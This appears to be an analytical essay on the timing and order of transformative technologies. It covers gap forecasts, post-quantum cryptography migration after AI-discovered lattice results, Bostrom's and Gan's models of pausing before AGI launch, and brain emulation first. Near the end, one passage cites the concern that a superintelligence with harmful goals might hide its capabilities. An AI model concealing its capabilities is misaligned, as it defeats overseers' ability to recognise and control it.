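Two complications reduce the effect of any effort to change the order. If nanotechnology has a 30 per cent chance of being impossible, no effort can change the order in those cases, so the expected effect is only 70 per cent as large. The technologies may also be coupled, so that work on one brings the other closer. If speeding up superintelligence by a year also brings nanotechnology forward by six months, the gap changes by only six months, which halves the effect.

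Whether or not the forecast follows a normal distribution, slightly speeding up or delaying one technology changes the odds of which arrives first in proportion to how likely the two are to arrive at almost the same time.

### When the length of the gap matters too

Considering only the order of arrival, as this section has done so far, makes sense if nanotechnology poses a transition risk, meaning a danger that comes from the transition itself. If it instead poses a state risk, which accumulates over time until superintelligence arrives to control it, then shortening the gap between the two technologies reduces the total risk even when their order stays the same.

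Speeding up superintelligence by a year shortens the dangerous period by a year in nearly every case where nanotechnology comes first, so the expected reduction in years is about equal to the probability of that order. With even odds, the expected reduction is half a year, whether s is 3 or 21. If nanotechnology is expected ten years earlier and s is 3, the reduction is almost a full year. At a state risk of 1 per cent a year, that would prevent nearly one percentage point of risk, even though the order is almost certain and speeding up superintelligence by a year changes its probability by only 0.05 percentage points.

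Uncertainty about dates is a much weaker objection to work on dangers that accumulate. Planners don't need to know whether a protective technology can arrive before the dangerous one if reducing its delay would also help.

### When a forecast should change the plan

A planner who can't influence either technology might still prepare differently depending on which will come first. Suppose there are two technologies, A and B, and two plans with these benefits, in any unit the planner likes:

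| | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 2 |
| Plan Y | 6 | 5 |

Let p be the probability that A comes first. Plan X is better if

10p + 2(1 − p) > 6p + 5(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

A planner whose estimate of p rises from 50 to 90 per cent should stay with X, even though the estimate has changed a lot. If the estimate instead falls to 40 per cent, the planner should switch to Y, though staying with X would lower the expected value by only 0.2. The two plans are almost equally good near the threshold, so it matters little whether the planner settles on 40 or 45 per cent.

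Wide uncertainty makes this choice less sensitive to changes in the central forecast. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3 years, Y becomes a better plan than X once B's expected lead reaches about half a year. If the standard deviation is 21 years, that lead must be almost four years. News that moves the forecast for B two years earlier could therefore change the better plan in the first case but not in the second.

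Sometimes no forecast could change the plan. If Y were worth only 1 when B comes first, X would be better in either order. Decision theorists would then say that X dominates Y, as masks dominated hospital beds for the health ministry in the first section.

In the original table, the better plan depends on which technology comes first, so knowing the order is useful. With even odds, X is worth 6 on average and Y is worth 5.5. A planner with a perfect forecast would choose X when A comes first and Y when B does, averaging 7.5, which is 1.5 more than always choosing X. If A were 95 per cent likely to come first, a perfect forecast would add only 0.15.

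Imperfect forecasts are worth less, and some are worth nothing. If A and B are equally likely, a forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time adds 0.8, but one who is right 55 per cent of the time adds nothing. When the second forecaster predicts B, A still has a 45 per cent chance, which is high enough that the planner should choose X anyway.

Greater uncertainty can make forecasting more valuable even as it makes pushing less valuable. Suppose A has an expected lead of ten years. As s rises from 10 to 40 years, the influence of a year's push falls from 2.4 points to 1.0, while the value of a perfect forecast of the order rises from about 0.5 to 1.2.

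However, a better forecast helps with choosing between X and Y only if it reduces uncertainty about the order. If economists worked out exactly how the common shock will turn out, the standard deviation of each date would fall from 15 years to about 2. That might be very useful for deciding how soon to start, but it wouldn't help with choosing between X and Y, because the common shock cancels out of the gap between the dates and the odds that A comes first stay the same. Planners who need to know the order should therefore ask forecasters which technology will come first, as well as when each will arrive.

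### How predictable are technological advances?

The smaller figures for s assume that each technology develops fairly steadily apart from the common shocks. Recent evidence from electronics suggests that advances are more abrupt. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two distributors of electronic components. They tracked the best products on the market on measures such as memory clock speed, and counted a substantial advance whenever the best performance improved by more than about 26 per cent from one observed year to the next.

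In a detailed study of 29 capabilities, a substantial advance was typically a jump followed by little change. Of the 63 episodes of substantial advance, 49 (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. Over the three years starting with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 per cent of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

They then tried to predict the jumps in a larger set of 204 capabilities. A simple model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as how much it had changed recently. A richer model added twenty indicators of the market, including competition between manufacturers and the number of products on sale. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023.

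The extra information made the forecasts worse. The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a capability that was about to advance than to one that wasn't. The model with the extra information scored about 4 percentage points lower on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident, since advances followed only 10 per cent of the time when it gave probabilities between 30 and 40 per cent.

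These are specifications for components such as memory chips, which are very different from superintelligence. The study also examined whether an advance would happen in a particular year, whereas someone planning for the order of two technologies may only need to know which decade each belongs to. Nor does it establish how closely the dates of different technologies move together. Two of the twenty indicators tracked related capabilities in the same product category, but M'Hamdi and Jeong didn't report what those two contributed on their own.

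Still, the result is a reason to distrust a gap forecast that claims to be accurate to within two or three years. If even well-documented commercial products improve in jumps that twenty market indicators don't help to predict, each transformative technology probably has a good deal of uncertainty that it doesn't share with the others, and that uncertainty won't cancel out of the gap between two dates. The result also suggests that gathering more indicators may not shrink s.

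### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Governments and companies are already working on a problem where order matters: they want post-quantum cryptography in place before a large quantum computer exists. Much of the internet's security relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without earlier contact (key establishment) and lets a computer check that a message or software update is genuine (digital signatures). The most common systems, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard for both kinds of computer.

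The protective technology has already been invented and standardised, but it will not have arrived until organisations have switched a vast number of devices and programs to it.

The usual rule for judging whether they are late comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, compared three lengths of time:

- x, the number of years for which the data must stay secret
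- y, the number of years that migration will take
- z, the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption.

Suppose an organisation's messages must stay secret for x years, replacing its encryption will take y years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption will be available in z years. The last message sent under the old system leaves in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If x + y > z, an attacker could record messages now and decrypt them while they still need to be secret.

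Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, migration will take 8 years, and a suitable quantum computer is 15 years away. The hospital will finish migrating seven years before the quantum computer arrives, but that order won't be enough to protect its records, because 20 + 8 is more than 15. An attacker who has kept copies will be able to read everything the hospital sends between now and the end of the migration, and those records will still be sensitive. The same is true of records sent in the past five years, which the hospital couldn't protect even if it migrated tonight.

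With recorded data, protection has to come first by at least x years, so the relevant gap in the gap model is z − (x + y). Digital signatures usually need a shorter lead, with x often close to zero, because an attacker can't retroactively fool a computer that checked a signature years ago.

### The official timetable

US deadlines differ by system. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a June 2026 executive order, directs federal agencies to move their high-value and high-impact systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier date for key establishment makes sense because vulnerable key establishment puts recorded messages at risk. These dates don't apply to national security systems. The order also calls for a proposed rule requiring certain contractors to comply with federal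 cryptographic standards by the end of 2030.

The military's strategy is similar. By the end of 2030, all its systems must support post-quantum cryptography or be in the process of being retired, and by the end of 2031 they must use it, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant earlier, from 1 January 2027. Otto also writes that the June order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030, but the order's text sets that date only for the systems above.

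The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, kept the 2035 date in its final transition report, published in October 2026. The report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), and disallows quantum-vulnerable public-key cryptography after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The security firm Encryption Consulting explains that NIST discourages "deprecated" algorithms but still permits them with restrictions, while systems following NIST's standards can't use "disallowed" algorithms at all.

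Under Mosca's rule, whether these deadlines are early enough depends on when attackers can break the old encryption. If an agency migrates at the end of 2030, a message that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before the end of 2040. Migrating at the end of 2035 moves that date to the end of 2045.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a forecaster expects the first successful attack at the end of 2045, with a standard deviation of 8 years. An agency that finishes migrating in 2035 has a 50 per cent chance of protecting its last ten-year secrets for the full ten years. Finishing five years earlier, in 2030, raises that chance to 73 per cent. When the chance is near 50 per cent, each year of faster migration adds about 5 percentage points.

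Agencies may not meet the deadlines. Geller reported in October that US government auditors had found that the transition to post-quantum encryption was lagging and that sensitive data could be exposed to future decryption (Geller, 2026, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*).

Common shocks reduce the uncertainty very little here, because a breakthrough in physics that brings quantum computers five years closer doesn't make an agency replace its equipment five years sooner. The gap between the replacement and the attack is therefore about as uncertain as the date of the attack itself. Organisations can still reasonably decide to hurry, because a serious breach would cost much more than hurrying. If it would cost 20 times as much, hurrying is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 5 per cent chance of preventing the breach. Most plausible forecasts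 for a quantum computer could fall on the same side of a threshold that low, in which case choosing between them wouldn't change the decision.

### What the findings of late 2026 changed

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic showed outside cryptographers results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The most striking result was a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which is in principle an attack on the replacement for today's encryption.

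In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, judged that the algorithm isn't a practical threat. The panel estimated that using it to break even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best attacks already known. The algorithm matters because, if somebody scaled up the standards in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards.

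On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some encryption already in use. The agencies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. Its guidance leaves the lattice standards in place.

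The NSA didn't say what the discoveries were or which systems they affect, and outsiders disagree about how to read its guidance. According to Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the list of algorithms that operators should look for that the very widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst disagrees, pointing out that the NSA already preferred larger curves and RSA keys in earlier guidance, so the list would probably look the same without any new attack. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

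A day later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with critical and high-risk systems. It also said that it and other cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections, given how quickly AI is improving as an analytic tool.

These events changed the meaning of z in Mosca's rule. In most discussions, z had meant the time until someone built a large quantum computer. It now has to mean the time until the first successful attack of any kind, including one that uses a mathematical shortcut AI finds for ordinary computers. Adding a second route can only bring the expected date closer. If a quantum computer and a mathematical breakthrough each had an independent 20 per cent chance of breaking today's encryption within ten years,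 the chance of at least one succeeding would be 36 per cent.

They also showed that the replacement encryption could fail. AI that is good at mathematics can bring forward attacks on both the old and the new systems. If it brought both forward by the same amount, it wouldn't change which system breaks first, but it would leave less time for a migration whose pace depends on budgets and hardware replacement.

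CIRG argues against waiting for a stronger standard to avoid migrating twice, because waiting would prolong the use of systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. The new standards therefore remain the better choice for protection against quantum computers, despite that attack.

The panel's other advice reduces the need to guess which system will fail first. It encourages hybrids, which combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. If a hybrid correctly combines an elliptic curve scheme with a lattice scheme, an attacker has to break both, although the hybrid needs more computation and data. The panel also recommends systems whose parts organisations can replace quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace and adapt algorithms while keeping systems secure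 and running. In Mosca's terms, agility reduces y, the migration time, when somebody next finds a weakness, but it doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

Hurst thinks organisations should migrate faster and make their systems easier to change, whichever side is right in the dispute about elliptic curves. That seems right for the decision to migrate, so knowing the NSA's secret would help little there. It could help much more if an organisation can't replace everything at once. If 256-bit curves are already weak, the organisation should replace the systems that use them first, ahead of those that use large RSA keys. Otherwise, it might do better to start with whatever data must stay secret longest.

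## Can a short stage between two technologies be worth planning for?

An intermediate stage is the period between the arrival of one transformative technology and the next. Few people would doubt that a thirty-year stage was worth planning for. A stage of only a few months may also be worth planning for if the first technology makes people work much faster, because they could then get a lot done in that time. Without that speedup, a short stage is easier to dismiss, since a government might take months just to arrange a hearing.

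### Rate times length

Suppose safety work removes the same proportion of the remaining risk in every week of the stage. If the risk is p_0 at the start, the work reduces it at a rate of r per year, and the stage lasts L years, the risk at the end is

p_0 × e^(−rL).

The stage's effect on the risk depends only on rL, the rate multiplied by the stage's length. Three months at a rate of 10 per year gives a product of 2.5, which cuts a 20 per cent risk to about 1.6 per cent. Twenty-five years at a rate of 0.1 per year gives the same product and so the same reduction.

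The short stage is still better, because state risk can build up while the work goes on. If the state risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving both the stage and the transition is about 98 per cent with the short stage and 77 per cent with the long one. Going ahead immediately would give 80 per cent, which is better than the result of working slowly for twenty-five years.

The rate of 10 per year is an extreme assumption, since it means the risk more than halves every month. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the rate were 1 per year, three months of work would cut the 20 per cent risk only to 15.6 per cent. People who disagree about whether a short stage matters may be disagreeing about this rate.

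### Binder's model

Damon Binder's 2021 rule, from the first section, is to deploy superintelligence when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success falls to the background hazard, or yearly state risk. It also shows how much AI risk to accept.

If the AI risk p falls at rate r, the chance of success, 1 − p, grows at a proportional rate of rp/(1 − p). Setting this equal to the hazard h and solving for p gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

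p* = h/(h + r).

If AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to deploy is when the risk reaches about 1 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent takes roughly thirty years to fall that far. If an intermediate stage raised the rate of decline, r, to 10 per year, the best risk level for deployment, p*, would drop to about 0.01 per cent, and people would reach it in nine months. Faster safety work therefore lets people deploy sooner and at a lower risk.

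Whoever controls the technology may not want to wait that long. Binder thinks most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so they face a larger hazard, h. A government that feared nuclear war might estimate its own hazard at about 1 per cent a year, and would then accept an AI risk of about 9 per cent.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers the same trade-off, but the hazard of waiting is much larger because it includes ordinary deaths. In the basic version, the yearly chance of dying is 1 in 40 until the launch of AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can) and 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. If AI risk again falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 19 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in Binder's example.

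In the model, the best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk and safety work reduces that risk by 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch immediately. At 10 per cent a year the best delay is 9.4 years, and at 90 per cent a year it is 1.7 years, because the work is soon done.

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time, which makes a short stage important. Phase 1 lasts until AGI first becomes available, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and large-scale deployment. In Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know exactly how the eventual AGI will work. In Phase 2, they can observe the real system under controlled conditions, modify it, and perhaps use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom expects a burst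 of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

The following table shows one version of his assumptions. The last two columns are calculated from them, starting with a 20 per cent risk when AGI becomes available.

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Rate times length | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
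| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 0.36 | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 0.29 | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 0.26 | 8.1% |
| 2d | Indefinite | 2% | – | – |

The first 3.6 months do more good than the five years of 2c. Even so, Bostrom's burst is modest compared with the example at the start of this section, because a fall of 70 per cent a year is a rate of about 1.2 per year, while the example's rate is 10.

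To find the best pause, Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, and that they are somewhat reluctant to gamble with their remaining years. These are some of the results, with safety improving by 5 per cent a year until AGI is available:

| AGI becomes available | 5% risk if launched today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
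|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of the pauses last between a few months and a few years. The same lengths recur because the assumed rate of progress drops suddenly at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Real progress would presumably slow more smoothly, so the exact figures don't mean much. The general pattern is more believable: if progress comes in an early burst, it is worth pausing until the burst ends, but not much longer.

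### Hurrying to the stage

If the burst begins only once AGI exists, it can make sense to reach AGI sooner and use some of the saved time for the pause. Bostrom tests this by letting the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well.

Suppose AGI would normally be 20 years away and launching it today would carry a 20 per cent risk. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause is 3.6 months. If the decision-maker can bring AGI forward, the best plan in the model is to get it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, about 19 years earlier than otherwise.

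On Bostrom's assumptions, the hurried launch carries a risk of about 10.5 per cent and the later one about 5 per cent. Hurrying still comes out ahead because, at a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, nearly two-fifths of the people alive at the earlier launch date would die before the later one. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would choose the slower plan, unless other existential risks exceeded about 0.3 per cent a year.

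Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the second half, pausing before launch, is more practical because technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, while company leaders or governments might be able to choose whether to pause. In the model, if AGI would normally arrive in five years and the starting risk is 80 per cent or more, the best launch date is at least two years after that arrival.

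The best pause also depends on what else arrives around the same time. AI just short of AGI could raise the death rate by helping people make bioweapons or start wars. If AGI is available now, with a starting risk of 20 per cent, a doubling of the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Anti-ageing medicine would lengthen the pause. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. The order of anti-ageing medicine and AGI therefore matters a lot in this model, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the medicine is to come first, which a commenter complained about in the paper's online discussion.

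### Testing during the pause

So far the decision-maker has known how dangerous the system is. In another version, they know only that the risk when AGI arrives is one of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe therefore passes four times out of five.

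A test like this can pick out terrible systems but not mediocre ones. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 10 or 80 per cent. If it passes once, the probability that its risk is 10 per cent rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If the two possible risks are 10 and 20 per cent, a pass raises that probability only to 53 per cent.

With testing, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, rather than fix a date in advance. Testing lengthens the average pause in some scenarios and shortens it in others. In the scenario from the first table, it lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If 2c progress is 10 per cent a year instead of 5, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increases the risk.

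These gains are small partly because the tests are weak and infrequent. At the assumed rates of progress, researchers would run only two tests in the first 1.3 years. Better tests could make a short stage much more valuable, provided the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when a system fails one.

### Whose interests count?

Most of the criticism concerns Bostrom's decision to count only the interests of people now alive. He says himself that the results don't support any policy on their own.

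The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people care about things beyond their own well-being, including what happens to people not yet born. He also thinks it would be wrong to take such a risk without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom doesn't discuss. And he suspects that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally, despite any disclaimers.

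Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, similarly argued in the online discussion that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that concern for relatives can also be a reason to move sooner, since people want their parents to live long enough to benefit. He defended studying one moral view at a time and said he wouldn't endorse this one as the whole truth.

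That seems a fair defence of writing the paper, but the results change a lot if people care even a little about future generations. Another commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the best delay for selfish people is eight months, which gives them 1,120 years on average. The less selfish group would wait eleven years and still expect about 1,008 years. The longer wait would lower the risk of extinction from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. In this version, none of the basic model's cases still favours an immediate launch.

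### Is the burst real, and is the pause safe?

Even someone who accepts Bostrom's values can also question the case for a late pause, which assumes that researchers will learn much faster once they have the real system. That assumption is open to doubt because, as a researcher said in an interview that Tom Reed summarised, experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence using weaker systems. If AGI is safe to study because it is weaker than the systems people most fear, the lessons may not carry over to those systems.

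Bostrom's model also leaves out any danger from the AGI itself before launch, while Gan assumes the opposite. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safer. The AI that the company already runs poses a state risk, and each step to a stronger system adds a transition risk. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks.

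Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months. Pausing at the beginning adds only about 0.2 per cent of risk a month, because the AI running during the pause is still fairly weak. On the same figures, pausing just before the end, with the strongest system running, would carry a chance of catastrophe of more than 40 per cent in the first month.

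Gan studies a plan in which the company puts all its computing power into safety for the first year, then resumes development. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original full-speed path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent even if safety research is only about 70 per cent as productive as Gan's scenario assumes. Under this plan, customers get nothing from the company for two and a half years.

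Gan allows that later research may be more productive, which would favour a later pause. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends on how much faster people learn from a more capable system and whether they can stop it from doing harm while they study it, and nobody knows either. Bostrom's late pause looks attractive if a company can keep an AGI securely contained, but otherwise much of the safety work has to happen before the AGI exists.

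Competition may also cut the pause short. Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker, whereas *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rival states, each weighing the chance of winning the race against the chance of causing a catastrophe by deploying too early. Each rival may also convince itself that it should hurry because it is the more careful one.

A company with a lead could still use it to work on safety. Bostrom finds this the least troubling kind of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. That might be enough for the initial 3.6-month burst but not for a pause of 1.3 years. Brain emulations that run faster than people could do more work during a short lead, and governments could try to impose a longer waiting period by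 law.

### Response time

An intermediate stage is useful only if people can act before it ends. Response time is how long they need to make use of the stage, including the time to notice that the first technology has arrived, decide what to do, and get staff, money and equipment into place.

Suppose the gap between two technologies has a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of 3, with the next technology arriving first if the gap is negative. With a normal distribution, the chance that the gap exceeds a response time R is

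1 − Φ((R − 2)/3).

An organisation that needs three years to respond has a 37 per cent chance of being ready before the stage ends. Cutting the response time to three months raises that chance to 72 per cent. It also raises the organisation's average working time in the stage from about nine months to 2.3 years, counting cases where it is too late as zero.

Preparation can therefore be worth more than a forecast. If using the stage is worth 100 and each attempt costs 20, the slow organisation gains about 17 on average by always trying. A perfect forecast of the gap would raise this to about 30 by preventing attempts that are bound to fail. Cutting the organisation's response time to three months would raise it to 52, even without a forecast. The organisation should therefore be willing to pay up to 13 for the forecast and up to 35 for the preparation.

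This isn't always true. If each attempt cost 60, the slow organisation wouldn't try at all without a forecast. A perfect forecast would then be worth about 15 and the faster response only 12, because avoiding wasted attempts would matter more than responding faster.

Response time matters even in Bostrom's model, which favours short stages by assuming that safety progress starts as soon as AGI becomes available. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and its system carries a 20 per cent risk. If its researchers need one month to start, they have five months to work and can cut the risk to about 13.5 per cent. If they need five months to start, they have one month left and can cut it only to about 18 per cent.

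Much of the delay is avoidable. A company could decide in advance which test results will count as the start of the stage, reserve computing power for safety work, choose the first experiments and practise them on weaker models. Outside researchers could arrange access and sign contracts beforehand. But Bostrom worries that calling for a pause too early could lead people to decide it had been pointless and make them less willing to pause when it would help.

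### When to ignore a stage

Some stages aren't worth special preparation, even if they could make a large difference to the outcome. One reason is that people may not recognise a stage until it is over. A plan that starts when AGI arrives, for example, is useless if nobody can tell that it has arrived. Bostrom accepts that superintelligence might emerge through many small advances and deployments, without a clear launch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that everyone in Washington would know if a company had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Haggstrom disagrees, because a superintelligence with harmful goals might hide how capable it is.

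It is also pointless to plan to act during a stage that will end before anyone can respond. If the gap is almost certainly under a month and the fastest possible response takes six months, the work has to happen before the stage starts. But planners should first check whether they can shorten the response time. Approving a new research programme might take a year, while one approved in advance, to start if a test gives a certain result, might begin within a week of that result.

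Finally, the best preparations may be the same with or without the stage. Suppose a foundation can fund either better security at AI companies or a standby research team. Better security would cut the total risk by 3 percentage points whether or not there is a usable stage. The team would cut it by 4 points if there is a usable stage and by nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a usable stage is above 75 per cent. With the gap in the earlier example, that chance is only 72 per cent even for a team that can respond in three months, so the foundation should fund security, as it would if it had never considered the stage.

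## Would it help if brain emulations came before superintelligent AI?

Some people who doubt that humanity can make superintelligence safe would like brain emulations to come first. An emulated person would start out with human values, might think much faster than a biological one, and could help design the AI that follows. The main objections are that emulations would bring their own dangers, and that people trying to build them may build something worse instead.

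### What an emulation requires

Sandberg (2014) explains in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that emulating a brain involves scanning it, working out what its circuits do, and running a simulation that matches the real brain function by function.

Scanning is hard mainly because of the brain's size. A human brain has 86 billion neurons joined by about 170 trillion synapses, and telling synapses apart takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres, according to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* Today's methods slice up the brain, which destroys it. Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can pick out the synapses. It might need only 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion, but nobody has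 yet combined the best tissue preparation with fast enough optics.

The simulation also needs rules for how each neuron behaves, which a wiring diagram doesn't provide. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses change over hours and days as a person learns, and a method that destroys the brain can't record these changes as they happen. Without rules for these slower changes, an emulation might act plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a lasting memory. If the rules were slightly wrong, it might resemble the original person after years on a powerful drug.

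Experts disagree about whether destructive scans can ever provide enough information to emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, propose combining automated scans with laboratory experiments on neurons. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts this would work, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses. He expects emulation to require nanoscale probes that can record from a living brain.

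Computing is the last requirement. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common AI chip, mostly because the state of every synapse has to fit in memory. Running an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour. The chips also have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which limits an emulation to about five times human speed with current equipment. These estimates are rough and were made with help from the AI model Claude, but a limit anywhere near five times human speed would considerably weaken the case for emulations.

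### The case for emulations first

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes emulation as an unstable stage. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so a world with emulations will also develop AGI unless research stops for good. The stage could also end if copies of a single person took over or if competition gradually eroded human values. The case for emulations therefore depends on whether they would make the next transition safer.

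Salamon thinks it would probably help if emulations came first. Emulations would be more or less like people, so a government could decide in advance whom to copy and under what rules. It is hard to plan this way for an AI whose design nobody knows yet. Copies of one person might also cooperate more easily. A laboratory could save an emulation's state, test how it behaves, and restart it as often as necessary, although she accepts that moral objections might prevent this. Faster computers would also speed up emulations, which would help them keep up with the AI programs they were supervising.

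She argues that even a short lead in emulation could be valuable for safety because emulations could work so fast. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the atomic bomb. If a country had the same lead in emulation and could run its emulations a thousand times faster than people, they would experience 4,000 years to design safety measures before anyone caught up. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a more extreme example, in which a six-month lead and a 100,000-fold speed-up give the emulations 50,000 years.

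In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a society in which emulations do nearly all the work because renting one costs less than hiring a person. He estimated that they would generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, and suggested that the era might last only a year or two by the calendar. An emulation could experience a thousand years in that time. Human legislatures might have time to pass only a few laws, so anyone who wanted to shape the era from outside would have to do most of the work before it began.

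Hanson's scenario only partly supports the argument that emulations would make AI safer. According to Eth, Hanson expected most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today, and perhaps better at coordinating. These traits would help them build a safe AI. But they would also live in a far more competitive economy, where a firm might treat safeguards as a luxury. Employers would also choose whom to copy based on profit, whereas the argument for emulations usually assumes that somebody chooses unusually ethical people.

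A commenter in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of a 2011 workshop on AI strategy, objected that fast emulations would help careless AI developers as well as careful ones. The commenter thought emulation would improve the odds of a good outcome only if safety researchers controlled most of the emulations, which might be as hard as solving the safety problem without them. Another participant answered that a group dominating emulation would have no strong reason to hurry on to AI. That may be true, but the argument then depends on who leads in emulation and by how much.

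The answer also depends heavily on how much faster than humans the emulations run. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives each emulation 20 years of experience, compared with 4,000 at 1,000 times human speed. The memo puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so 1 per cent of that stock could run 20 emulations. Over four years, they would do 400 years of work, about as much as 100 people, for a chip bill of roughly $28 billion. Twenty copies of a brilliant researcher might be worth more than 100 ordinary researchers, but a rich country could hire 100 very good ones for much less.

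### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's main doubt about developing emulations first is that people would still have to face AI afterwards. Mature AI would be more powerful than emulation and would make it obsolete for most purposes, but emulation wouldn't make AI obsolete. If AI comes first, there may be just one dangerous transition. If emulations come first, there are two, and the safety they add to the second has to make up for the danger of the first.

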